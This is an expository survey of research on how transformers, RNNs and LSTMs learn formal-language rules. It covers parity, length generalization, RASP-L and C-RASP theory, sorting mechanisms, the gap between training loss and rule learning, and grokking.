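Modular sums and the one-bit memory both suit a network that carries a state forward, so they may favor the LSTM. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures on 18 formal languages, which are sets of strings with an exact rule for membership. The network reads a string and classifies it as inside or outside the language. Every network had five layers and about 64,000 weights. The training set had 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500 symbols. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for six of the languages.

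| A string belongs if | Transformer | Plain RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has an odd number of 1s | 56% | 71% | 90% |
| It states the right result of a calculation modulo 5 | 69% | 100% | 98% |
| Its two types of bracket nest properly, at most three deep | 70% | 95% | 91% |
| It has more 1s than 0s | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| It starts with a 1 | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| Its first and last symbols match | 99% | 60% | 83% |

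The transformer came first only on the last three of these, and on none of the other 12 languages. Butoi and colleagues relate this to how sensitive the answer is to changes in single symbols. For example, changing any digit of a string changes its parity, but only the first digit affects whether it starts with a 1.

To find the best each architecture could do, they also used strings of up to 80 symbols to guide training and took the best of 40 runs. The transformer still reached only 60% on parity, while both recurrent networks reached 100%. But some of the gap may be due to the transformers' sinusoidal encoding, because most test strings were longer than any in training.

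The form of the task can also reverse a result. In an earlier study by Delétang and colleagues, networks had to output an answer instead of judging whether a string belonged to a language. Transformers struggled to tell whether the first and last symbols matched, while recurrent networks did very well.

### When the number of examples misleads

Comparisons like these can go wrong when the amount of training data varies together with something else. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on strings made up only of a's and strings that follow a parity rule. If parity strings are rare and the model handles them badly, the reason could be that parity is hard or that the model saw too few examples. Changing the mix also changes the typical length of the training strings, which could affect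 the result.

To separate these causes, they developed a way to generate training data in which a chosen symbol or step occurs an exact number of times. They compared this with the usual method of generating data without controlling this number and then measuring how performance varies with it. The data came from 50-state automata, machines that produce strings by moving at random between states.

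With the usual method, the models appeared to get worse at predicting a symbol as it became more common, up to about 250 occurrences. This was because the automata that rarely produced the symbol were easier to learn. When the researchers fixed the number of occurrences directly, performance improved with more examples.

The gap on parity remained under this stricter method. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. Error here is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true ones. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each architecture at only one size, without tuning, and don't present this as a thorough comparison. Ebrahimi and colleagues varied size and learning rate. They also set the number of training examples directly, so their sample sizes don't have the bias of the usual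 method.

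## Which rules transformers apply correctly to longer sequences

Transformers do poorly on parity and make occasional errors on a one-bit memory, but they extend some other rules well beyond their training range. Zhou and colleagues argued this at ICLR in 2024. Their main example was counting from one number to another. Training on counts of up to 50 numbers was enough for counts of 100, and models with a training limit of 60 or more were almost perfect up to 150, the longest length tested.

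Two features of the training affected how well the models handled longer counts. Zhou and colleagues packed several counts into each training window and shifted them by a random amount, so that every position vector received training. They also included counts of every length up to the maximum. When every training sequence had the same length, the models didn't extend to longer counts at all.

### One program for every length

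A transformer can extend a task if it carries out a procedure that doesn't depend on length. For counting from a to b, this procedure chooses each next token:

1. Find the latest start marker and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
2. Look at the last token. If it is the sign that ends the prompt, output a. If it is b, output the end marker.
3. Otherwise, output the last number plus one.

Zhou and colleagues wrote this as a program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. A RASP program has no loops or branches. Each line either transforms every position separately, as a feed-forward layer does, or combines information across positions, as attention does. RASP-L allows only small whole numbers and very little arithmetic on positions. A program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't halve a position to find the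 middle of the input. Position vectors that support halving for 20 tokens may not support it for 50.

According to the RASP-Generalization Conjecture, a transformer will probably extend a task to longer sequences if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

Short programs can solve four of the tasks: counting from a to b, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. To copy such a string, the model finds the earlier occurrence of the last symbol it wrote and outputs the symbol that followed it. If symbols repeat, the model has to choose among several earlier occurrences, which takes arithmetic on positions. The models performed all four tasks correctly on longer sequences, but failed on longer sequences when copying with repeats, adding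 and computing parity.

### Repairing parity with a new format

On parity, the models did no better than chance on strings five or more digits longer than those in training. RASP-L has no loop, so a program can't update the parity digit by digit. Zhou and colleagues therefore labelled the digits and had the model write out its progress. For the string 0 0 1 1 0, the new format is:

input: a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0

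output: + c − d +

A plus means the number of 1s so far is even, and a minus means it is odd. The model writes the label of each 1 followed by the new sign, and the last sign is the answer. Each step now needs only the next 1 and the previous sign. Some models trained on sequences of up to 30 digits were perfect on 50-digit sequences, as were all the models trained on up to 40 digits.

Writing intermediate steps doesn't always help a transformer handle longer strings. In another format, the model first wrote the number of ones modulo 10 and then the parity, but it failed on longer strings because it still had to find the total in one step. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, written steps lowered accuracy because producing them required a more complicated program than producing the answer directly.

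Addition shows the same pattern. With labelled digits, writing the answer from right to left lets the model work out each carry from the digit it has just written. Most models trained this way on more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Models that wrote the answer from left to right all failed on those sums, until Zhou and colleagues trained them on a balanced mix of short and long carries.

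These experiments support the conjecture better than a list of easy and hard tasks would, because Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to choose changes that then had the expected effect. But there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task, so a task may look hard only because nobody has found a short program for it. The results on the modified parity task also don't show that a transformer can compute parity in a single pass.

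### Does counting from a to b test counting?

Chang and Bisk object that this task only requires the model to recall which number comes next and check when to stop, without ever counting objects.

In the experiment, the model has a separate token for each number from 0 to 154, and the training counts can start and end anywhere in that range. Every step in a test count from 20 to 119 has therefore occurred in shorter training counts, so a table of 154 successors is enough to get each step right. The range also limits the tests to 56 different sequences at length 100 and six at length 150.

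A table of successors with a stopping check gives the right output for every valid input, so it counts as a rule for this task. A model that had memorised whole sequences would have failed at length 100. The result shows that a transformer can apply a learned step to its own output many more times than it did in training.

This result doesn't show that the model can connect a number word to a quantity. Chang and Bisk's models couldn't do that above 50, even though they could recite the list of number words to 100. The results don't conflict, because the tasks require different rules.

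### From RASP-L to C-RASP

The RASP-L conjecture is too loose to prove because it doesn't define "short" or "varied enough" exactly. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved a formal version based on a different language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. It can compare these counts, combine the results with "and", "or" and "not", and use them as conditions for further counts.

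A C-RASP program can check that brackets balance, for example, by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It marks a position as bad if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. At the end, it accepts the string if the two counts are equal and no position is bad. No C-RASP program can compute parity, because no fixed list of comparisons can separate odd from even counts of every size.

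*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem, which concerns an idealised learner that receives every input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then once the training inputs are long enough, the transformer the learner picks is also correct on all longer inputs. The theorem doesn't give the length required. Real training also differs from this ideal, because it uses only a sample of inputs and isn't guaranteed to find the simplest fit.

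### How long the training sequences must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates. Their argument is that a short sequence can stand in for a long one. If a model responds only to the proportions of a's and b's, it treats 600 a's and 400 b's just like three a's and two b's, so training on five letters already settles its answer. For one-layer models, they prove that a sufficient training length is at most proportional to the larger of these two numbers:

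2^(p/γ)

L²·Δ⁷·m⁶·τ² / ε²

Here p is the precision in bits, γ is the smallest difference between two unequal attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. The positional encoding repeats after Δ positions, τ is how far back relative distance affects attention, m is the vocabulary size, and ε is the error allowed.

With 16 bits of precision, the first number is 65,536 if γ is 1 and more than four billion if γ is one half. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second number by 64. On many tasks, small models generalize to longer sequences after training on sequences far shorter than these numbers, so the formula is more useful for identifying what makes a task harder than for predicting the training length it needs. Izzo and colleagues report that their experiments agree with the formula's trends.

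No such formula can exist for C-RASP as a whole. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this for programs with two or more levels of counting, which correspond to transformers with two or more layers. A C-RASP program can check whether the letter counts in a string solve a given equation in whole numbers. It accepts the strings that encode a solution and rejects all others, so if the equation has no solution, it behaves exactly like a program that rejects everything. If a formula gave a length sufficient to tell any two programs apart, a computer could test all strings up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

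This is a worst-case statement. Each program still has some sufficient training length, which may be short for an ordinary task.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove a positive result for transformers with fixed numerical precision. The sufficient length grows at most exponentially with the size of the program, and in some cases exponential growth is unavoidable. For example, a program that accepts strings with more than 1,000 a's needs only ten binary digits to write the number 1,000, but the shortest string that distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything has 1,001 letters.

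### The compression result

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) improves the bound on the number of training strings needed for fixed-precision programs and C-RASP programs with one level of counting. The proof uses short descriptions of long strings, such as "write a 1,001 times". If two such programs differ at all, they differ on some string whose compressed description is only polynomially longer than the programs. An exponential number of training strings is therefore enough, whereas the previous estimate was doubly exponential. The strings themselves can still be exponentially long.

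The result may explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP theory. In this task, a string is valid if it has an even number of a's and at most 2k of them. A C-RASP program can check whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k, so the theory predicts that transformers will apply the rule correctly to longer strings. But trained transformers fail even when the strings contain at most 50 a's.

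The program for limited parity needs k + 1 separate comparisons. A program that checks for more than k a's needs one, and its size grows only with the number of digits in k. The new bound on the number of training strings is therefore exponential in k for limited parity but polynomial in k for the threshold. In experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers applied the threshold rule to longer strings almost perfectly but failed to do so for limited parity.

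The experiments fit the explanation but don't confirm it. The bound gives a number of strings that is enough, but limited parity might need far fewer. It also assumes a learner that can compare every possible program with the data, whereas transformers learn by gradually adjusting their weights.

### Two languages that look almost the same

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) identifies exactly which regular languages have a C-RASP program and gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a language has one. For example, the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, in any order, has a C-RASP program, but the language built from ab and aabb does not. No earlier theory explained why transformers would treat these two languages differently.

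In the first language, the difficult moment is when the b's outnumber the a's by one. This happens after the first letter of bbaa, when the next letter must be b, and after the third, when it must be a. A program can tell these apart by computing

D = (positions so far where b's lead by one) − 2 × (positions so far where b's lead by two)

D is 1 after the first letter and 0 after the third. Each complete bbaa adds 2 and subtracts 2, and ab changes nothing, so this holds however many blocks came before.

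In the second language, the a's lead by one during both ab and aabb, so no such balance exists. Compare these two beginnings:

ab ab aab

ab aabb a

Both strings contain four a's and three b's. After the first, the next letter must be b, but after the second it can be either letter. The correct prediction depends on what happened most recently, as in the one-bit memory task. C-RASP cannot store a value that later input can overwrite any number of times.

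Yang, Veseli and colleagues found that trained transformers perform very differently on the two members of this pair. They also tested transformers on 125 regular languages, training them on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. After each symbol, the model had to report the state of a machine that recognises the language. The models stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program. Accuracy fell quickly on the other languages, and ten times as much training data didn't help.

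For each language, the researchers chose the model settings that did best on the longest test strings, then reported the best run. This selection favors success, so the failures are more convincing than the successes. Averages over the five best runs showed the same split between successes and failures. None of the models had positional encoding, and Yang, Veseli and colleagues expect that models with it would need a different theory.

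### How well the predictions hold

C-RASP also came first in a broader comparison. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, from October 2026, derives predictions from seven theories for up to 19 tasks and checks them against small trained transformers. The first column of results is for new inputs of the same sizes as in training. The second is for models trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256.

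| Theory | Main idea | Correct, training sizes | Correct, larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Attention counts positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | Each head attends to one earlier token | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow logic circuits | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Little information can pass from earlier to later tokens | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | Shallow circuits that can also count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
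| MPC | Positions exchange messages in rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard if changing one bit often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Always predicting failure | – | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 |

The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the published outcomes. Most of these tasks are hard for small transformers, so a theory can score well by predicting failure. Of the six theories that cover all the tasks, only C-RASP does better on larger sizes than always predicting failure.

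One of C-RASP's three wrong predictions on these tasks involves retrieval, where the model must find the previous occurrence of the last symbol and output the symbol that followed it. C-RASP predicts that transformers will fail on longer sequences because it treats attention as an equal average over earlier tokens, whereas real attention can pick out a token by its content. Trained transformers did handle longer sequences in the simple version of the task. The paper also proves that some retrieval tasks require an exponentially large C-RASP program, although a single small attention head can solve them.

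The other two failures are harder to explain because C-RASP can handle the languages involved, which consist of brackets with limited nesting depth. Yang, Veseli and colleagues even prove that such languages are the building blocks of every regular language in C-RASP. Yet none of the models tested in the October paper could extend them to size 256. Strict grading may explain some of the disagreement. A string counted as correct only if every position was right, and the pass mark was 90%. A model that got 99.9% of positions right would get only about 77% of 256-symbol strings right if its errors were independent.

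### Two ways to sort a list

Even when a short program exists for a task, a transformer may learn a different procedure. Sorting takes one line of RASP-L, but Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that the same design can learn two different procedures. Their two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer and no positional encoding, reads 16 different numbers in random order and must write them from smallest to largest.

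Gatmiry and colleagues trained many copies of a transformer that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies they compared all sorted random lists of 16 items perfectly. When the second attention layer was removed, some models still sorted perfectly, while the others' accuracy fell to almost zero. They call the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. Only the two-stage models sorted much longer random lists almost perfectly.

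In a single-stage model, attention goes from the number just written to the next larger one and to several numbers above that. The rest of the network apparently picks the right one. At the training length, an average of 3.6 numbers receive noticeable attention, compared with 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage model. On lists eight times as long, the first layer's average is 8.7 in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage models.

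Longer lists are harder because their numbers lie closer together. For K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap after sorting is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, that is about 15 for a list of 16 and 2 for a list of 128. Single-stage models also fail on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as the numbers from 41 to 56 in shuffled order. These are valid inputs of the training length, so the single-stage procedure is a shortcut, although random test lists of that length almost never reveal it.

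To find out what the two layers do, the researchers forced each one to attend to a chosen number and checked whether the model then wrote that number. When the next number was far away, the model almost always wrote the number chosen for the second layer, while the first layer had little direct influence. When the next number was close, either layer could determine the output, but how strongly varied between models. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. When the current number was 250, the second layer usually attended most to a number between 250 and the one the first layer attended to.

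Even with the two-stage procedure, every model failed when the gap to the next number was large enough. Such gaps become rarer as lists get longer, so tests on long random lists don't reveal these failures.

Small changes to the design or the starting weights decide which procedure wins:

| Setting | Vocabulary size | Share of two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers start with weights of scale 0.01 | 128 | 26% |
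| Second layer starts at 0.013 | 128 | 100% |
| First layer starts at 0.012 | 128 | 0% |
| Embedding dimension 32 | 256 | 100% |
| Embedding dimension 80 | 256 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights develops first. If that is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second becomes useful. Larger vocabularies favoured the two-stage procedure, while larger embeddings favoured the single-stage one. This suggests that a model uses its second layer when one layer cannot easily distinguish the numbers.

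Using more layers does not always help. Single-stage models handled longer lists better when the task was to find only the smallest number. In the sorting task, when each layer had two heads, every model was single-stage and could sort longer lists.

### Can one architecture suit every task?

An architecture's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some procedures rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Researchers can change this bias to suit a task, but the change may make other tasks harder. Teney, Jiang and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (July 2026).

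Researchers replaced two fixed functions in a small transformer, the softmax in attention and the activation function in the feed-forward layer, with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves for one task, froze them, and used them in new models trained from scratch on that task and others. The eight tasks included addition, copying, checking brackets and finding an item in a list.

A tuned design often learned the task it was tuned for faster, and its results varied less between random seeds. On ordinary addition, it learned two to three times as fast. Tuning also helped with longer sequences. In the copying task, the researchers trained the weights on strings of up to 10 symbols and tuned the curves on strings of up to 15. Accuracy on strings of 16 to 20 symbols rose but stayed below 100%.

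Few of these gains carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as ordinary addition and addition with reversed digits. Many tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for. Teney and colleagues compared accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, so some of those designs may just have learned more slowly. On English text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better between datasets.

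The study shows that a design tuned for one algorithmic task usually doesn't suit another. Teney and colleagues never tuned the curves on several tasks at once, so a design that suits them all may still exist.

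## What training loss shows about whether the rule was learned

Researchers usually track training by watching the loss fall. This alone doesn't show whether the loss falls when the model learns the rule, whether a low loss means the model has learned it, or whether following the rule gives the lowest loss. In small tasks, researchers know at which positions the rule determines the next token, so they can answer each question separately.

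### Loss can fall before the model follows the rule

Mahajne and Moldwin recorded the loss and the *rule error* while they trained their two-dimensional transformer to follow each plus sign with the most recent even number. Rule error is the share of wrong answers at positions where the rule determines the answer, which here are those right after a plus sign. The loss dropped steeply for about the first 2,000 of 20,000 training steps and then more slowly. The rule error stayed near 90% until about step 7,500 and later fell to nearly zero.

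A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how the loss could fall so far without the model learning the rule. The program that generates the data chooses a plus sign with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the eleven numbers at random. Right after a plus sign, it always writes the latest even number. Plus signs are therefore never adjacent, so they fill 0.3/1.3 of the positions, or about 23%, not the 30% the paper gives. The rule determines the token right after each plus sign, which covers another 23% of the positions.

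| What the model knows | Average penalty per token |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so all 12 tokens get equal probability | 2.48 |
| How often each token occurs | 2.36 |
| Also that an even number follows every plus sign | 2.17 |
| Also which even number, with the whole sequence in view | 1.76 |
| The same, with at most eight tokens in view | 1.84 |

Where the next token is random, even a perfect model has an average loss of 2.29. These positions make up 77% of the total, so they contribute 1.76 to the overall average loss. A model that has learned only that one of the six even numbers must follow a plus sign has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79, at the other 23% of positions, which adds 0.41.

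The value in the last row is higher because the model reads windows of eight tokens, and a plus sign early in a window may have no even number before it. If windows start at random places and all eight positions count equally, this is true of about 18% of plus signs. No model could get more than a sixth of those right on average, so a rule error near zero suggests that Mahajne and Moldwin's measure leaves most of them out.

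Nearly half of the possible fall in loss, from 2.48 to 2.17, therefore requires no retrieval. This fits Mahajne and Moldwin's explanation that the model first learns the overall token probabilities and how to tell the plus sign apart from the numbers. Rule error barely reflects this early learning. A model that had learned only the token frequencies would always predict a plus sign, the most common token, and be wrong every time. A model that had learned to write some even number would still be wrong 83% of the time.

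Plots of the model's vectors during training show a similar order of events. The embedding of the plus sign moves away from the numbers within the first few thousand steps. The even and odd numbers separate clearly between steps 5,000 and 10,000, around when the rule error starts to fall. In the finished model, the six even numbers are spread out, while the five odd numbers sit close together because the rule never requires the model to distinguish between them. The vectors for the eight positions form a rough ladder, which lets attention favour later even numbers. The output stage divides the lower half of the plane into one zone for each even number, and every plus sign starts in that half.

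The less often a rule applies, the less learning it lowers the average loss. If the program chose a plus sign 1% of the time instead of 30%, a model that went from predicting only that the number is even to predicting the correct number would lower its average loss by less than 0.02, which someone watching the loss curve could easily miss.

The loss can also stay flat while a model makes progress. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studied transformers with one or two layers on tasks such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. Performance plateaued for many steps and then improved abruptly, but attention to the relevant tokens had been improving gradually before the loss dropped.

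### A low loss doesn't guarantee the rule

Two small transformers without feed-forward layers learned to continue sequences of 24 letters, in which a block of six letters repeats four times. One had a single layer, with a small change to its attention, and the other had two. Their average test losses were 1.24 and 1.40. They then received inputs that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF:

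| Continuation | Loss, one layer | Loss, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first block | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Repeats the second block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The one-layer model typically assigned a probability of about 37% to a letter that continued the first block and 48% to one that continued the second. For the two-layer model, the figures were 48% and 0.2%. So the two models behaved very differently even though their test losses were fairly similar.

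This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an input with two different blocks breaks the rule of the task, so neither continuation is correct. The test losses also differ by 0.16, and both are well above the roughly 0.81 that a perfect model would reach.

A failure on valid inputs is stronger evidence that the models had not learned the rule. When the repeated block had the form AABBCC, both models had a loss of 2.31, because they had learned to avoid writing the same letter twice in a row, which usually helps but is wrong for these sequences. Only one random block in 17,576 has this form, so the failure adds less than 0.0001 to the average loss.

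In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) compared models whose losses were closer. They trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave the models eight-letter prompts that can't begin such a string, such as ones with an a after a b, and checked whether the completed string had equal numbers of a's and b's.

| Training | Validation loss | Completed with equal numbers |
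|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 44% |
| With added examples of unequal completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With added examples of equal completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The validation loss doesn't reflect these differences because such prompts never occur in the validation data. Results of 0% and 83% are both possible with a low loss, but they required extra training examples. Ordinary training gave results between 34% and 63% across 20 random seeds.

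These prompts are also invalid inputs, but Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for inputs that are possible but extremely rare. It concerns a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt. For any difference in loss, however small, another model exists whose loss is within that difference but which gives the wrong answer once the prompts are long enough. This is possible because rare inputs add little to the average loss. If a model incurs an extra penalty of 5 on one input in a million, its average loss rises by only 0.000005.

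A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can change after it has mastered the training task. When Li and colleagues trained their one-layer bracket models without weight decay, some ended up comparing totals. Earlier in training, these models had often seemed to judge the deciding strings by the first bracket alone, even though they were already at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. With weight decay, every one-layer model ended up comparing totals.

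Which tokens count towards the loss can also influence the procedure a model learns. In another small experiment, two eight-layer transformers learned to combine up to six symmetries of a triangle, where the order matters. For one, the loss covered only the final answer at first and then all tokens, while for the other it covered all tokens throughout. Both got nearly all the final answers right.

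In the first model, most of the running results appeared in successive layers, and erasing the layers that held them destroyed its accuracy. The second model showed no running results, and its final answer began to appear too early for it to have worked through six successive steps. It may have stored all 46,656 combinations of six symmetries, or it could have combined neighbours in pairs, which takes about three layers. Both procedures are rules if each gives the right answer for every combination. The effect of the scoring also varied between random seeds.

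### The rule may not have the lowest loss

Training lowers a network's loss on a finite sample of data. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested whether an exactly correct network would have the lowest loss on such a sample.

Lan and colleagues also use strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. At each step before the first b, another a follows with probability 0.7. Once the first b appears, the rule determines every remaining symbol, including the end marker. They built an LSTM by hand that stores the number of a's minus the number of b's in its memory. Weights of 127 push its gates fully open or shut, which prevents the gradual leak described in an earlier section. This network gives exactly the right probabilities for strings of any length, but its loss is still above zero because the number of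 a's is random.

They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random seed and the methods meant to prevent *overfitting* (fitting accidents of the training sample). For each of three networks, the table gives the lowest training loss and the highest accuracy in a small neighbourhood around it. Accuracy is the share of correct answers at positions where the rule determines the answer, for strings with 1 to 1,500 a's.

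| Network | Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 0.358 | 100% |
| Best trained network | 0.358 | 77% |
| Best network trained without early stopping or an added penalty | 0.357 | 65% |

The best trained network was correct on strings with up to 72 a's. At 73, it began to predict the end one b too early. It still scored 77% because most of the fixed positions in a long string require another b.

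This is possible because finite datasets contain mostly short strings. The training set for this network had 950 strings, none with more than 21 a's. Only about one string in 2,600 has 22 or more a's, and about one in 200 billion has 73 or more, so failing on these long strings adds almost nothing to the training loss.

A network can lower its training loss by fitting chance variation in the short strings. At the first step, about 285 of the 950 strings should contain no further a's, but a random sample might easily have 270 or 300. A network that matches the sample's proportion gets a lower training loss than the exact network, which gives the true probability. The exact network therefore isn't at a minimum of the standard loss.

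Two common remedies, L1 and L2, penalize large weights. L1 adds up the weights' absolute values, and L2 adds up their squares. Both penalties work against exact counting, which needs large weights to keep the gates fully open. At the weakest setting, the loss with the L1 penalty was 250 near the hand-built network and 17 near the best trained one. With L2, the corresponding losses were 37,200 and 42.

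The choice of 127 exaggerates the gap, because weights of about 18 would open the gates fully in 32-bit arithmetic. With those weights, the hand-built network's figures would fall to roughly 35 and 750, still higher than the trained network's.

Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, *minimum description length*:

total = bits needed to describe the network + bits needed to describe the data using the network

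The objective counts the bits in each weight's numerator and denominator when the weight is written as a fraction. A whole number such as 127 needs few bits, whereas the much smaller 0.02234 needs many because it equals 1,117/50,000. The objective therefore penalises detail rather than size. The hand-built network scored 3,920, compared with 5,880 for the best trained network, and none of the nearby networks tested scored lower than the hand-built one.

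Lan and colleagues examined only a single plane through a space of about a hundred weights, so they can't rule out a better-scoring network that counts incorrectly. The comparison also gives the hand-built network an advantage because most of its weights are zeros or whole numbers, which have shorter descriptions than the long decimals training produces. Description length favours a simple fit to the data, which isn't always the correct rule.

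Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six artificial languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started from exactly correct recurrent networks and used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve the objective. For a small fragment of English, a search using only the standard loss and a cap on network size produced a network whose training loss was 4% below the correct network's but whose test loss was 39% above the optimum.

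With description length, the test loss in the same task was 2% above the optimum. That is much better, but the search still hadn't kept the correct solution. The final network gave zero probability to a word that could correctly come next. The test loss was also 2% above the optimum for strings with two types of nested bracket.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, did much less damage in the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could apply it. Without a penalty on the weights, training from the correct solution raised the test loss by at most about 0.2% of the optimum. With an L1 or L2 penalty, the increase reached about 4%. So the standard loss does move a network away from the correct solution, but in these tasks only slightly on average. Small average changes may still matter for long strings, which contribute very little to the test loss.

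Description length isn't yet a practical replacement for the usual training loss. It doesn't change smoothly with the weights, which gradient descent requires. Abudy and colleagues used evolutionary search instead, running each search on about 250 processor cores, and they haven't tested the method on transformers.

The problem of accidental frequencies doesn't arise if the rule determines every answer in the training data. A model that assigns probability 1 to the rule's answers then has zero loss, the lowest possible, but so can a model that uses a stored list of answers. The question for such tasks is whether a model learns the rule or the list, and when.

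### When models learn the rule and when they memorise

A model's training loss can fall close to zero long before the model can handle new examples. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) traces the discovery to Power and colleagues, who reported it in 2022 for tasks such as modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. A network can store the answers to the pairs it was trained on and still fail on the rest, then much later get almost all of the rest right.

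The training loss can't show the change from memorising to generalising, because the memorised answers have already lowered it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise, and tests whether these times predict how large a model must be to grok.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, examined what changes inside a recurrent network. They trained it to report the parity of strings of 0s and 1s and treated the hidden state after each string as a separate state of a machine. In one run, the training data included every string of up to 10 digits. The network first developed a tree of states, with a separate branch for each string. This fits the training data but has no general procedure for longer strings.

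As the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Parity needs only two states, odd and even, so strings with the same parity can share a state. Once enough states had merged, every new digit led back to an existing state, and the network could process strings of any length. The loss on longer strings then fell at the same time for every length Van Rossem and Saxe tested, up to 10,000 digits.

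They attribute the merging to the network's smoothness. Suppose two strings have similar hidden states and need the same answer, but the network gets only one right. Moving the other string's state towards that one's improves the answer, so training can pull the two together. In their theory, states merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition. Merging also required enough training data and small initial weights. Otherwise, the network kept its tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 digits.

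The parity result also qualifies Lan and colleagues' view that networks fail to find exact solutions because of standard objectives, since an ordinary loss was enough to find one here. Each parity input has one correct answer, and the task needs only two states, whereas matching a's and b's requires an unlimited count and exact probabilities.

Transformers may learn differently. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and found no clear merging in its hidden vectors, although its attention patterns split and then merged.

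Models can also learn part of a rule before the rest. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) used languages defined by two rules, such as equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first. During training, a model first identified the strings that obey one of the rules, then narrowed these to the strings that obey both.

In grokking, models memorise the training examples before they learn the rule. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, found the opposite order in models that generate new examples. Their training examples have 36 bits, divided into groups of equal size, and the rule is that each group must contain an even number of ones. They recorded the step at which more than 90% of the generated examples followed the rule and the step at which more than 10% were exact copies of training examples. Between these two steps, a model mostly generates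 examples that are new and follow the rule.

The main experiments used diffusion models, which generate an example by gradually removing random noise. With 4,096 training examples, these models needed about 1,000 training steps to learn the rule for groups of two bits, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They didn't learn it for groups of nine or more within a million steps.

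The size of the groups hardly affected when copying began. That depended mainly on the number of training examples, N:

diffusion model: about 35 × N^1.14 steps

GPT-style transformer: about 2.1 × N^0.97 steps

With 4,096 examples, the formulas give about 460,000 steps before memorisation for the diffusion model and 6,700 for the transformer. Doubling the number of examples roughly doubles both. More data therefore helps mainly by delaying memorisation, which leaves time to learn a harder rule. The diffusion models didn't learn the rule for groups of six from 1,024 or 2,048 examples but did from about 4,000 or more. Larger models learned the rule sooner but also memorised sooner.

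The number of bits a rule involves didn't by itself determine how hard the rule was to learn. The models learned to put a fixed number of ones in each 36-bit example about as quickly as they learned parity for groups of two or three bits. Changing the required number of ones made little difference.

Training loss can keep falling after a model has learned the rule. For a GPT-style transformer trained on 4,096 examples made of six-bit groups, guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 per bit. The rule fixes one bit in six, so learning it lowers the average to 0.578. A model that only reproduces training examples, all with equal probability, has a loss of ln 4,096 per example, or 0.231 per bit. By this calculation, going from the rule to memorisation lowers the training loss three times as much as going from guessing to the rule.

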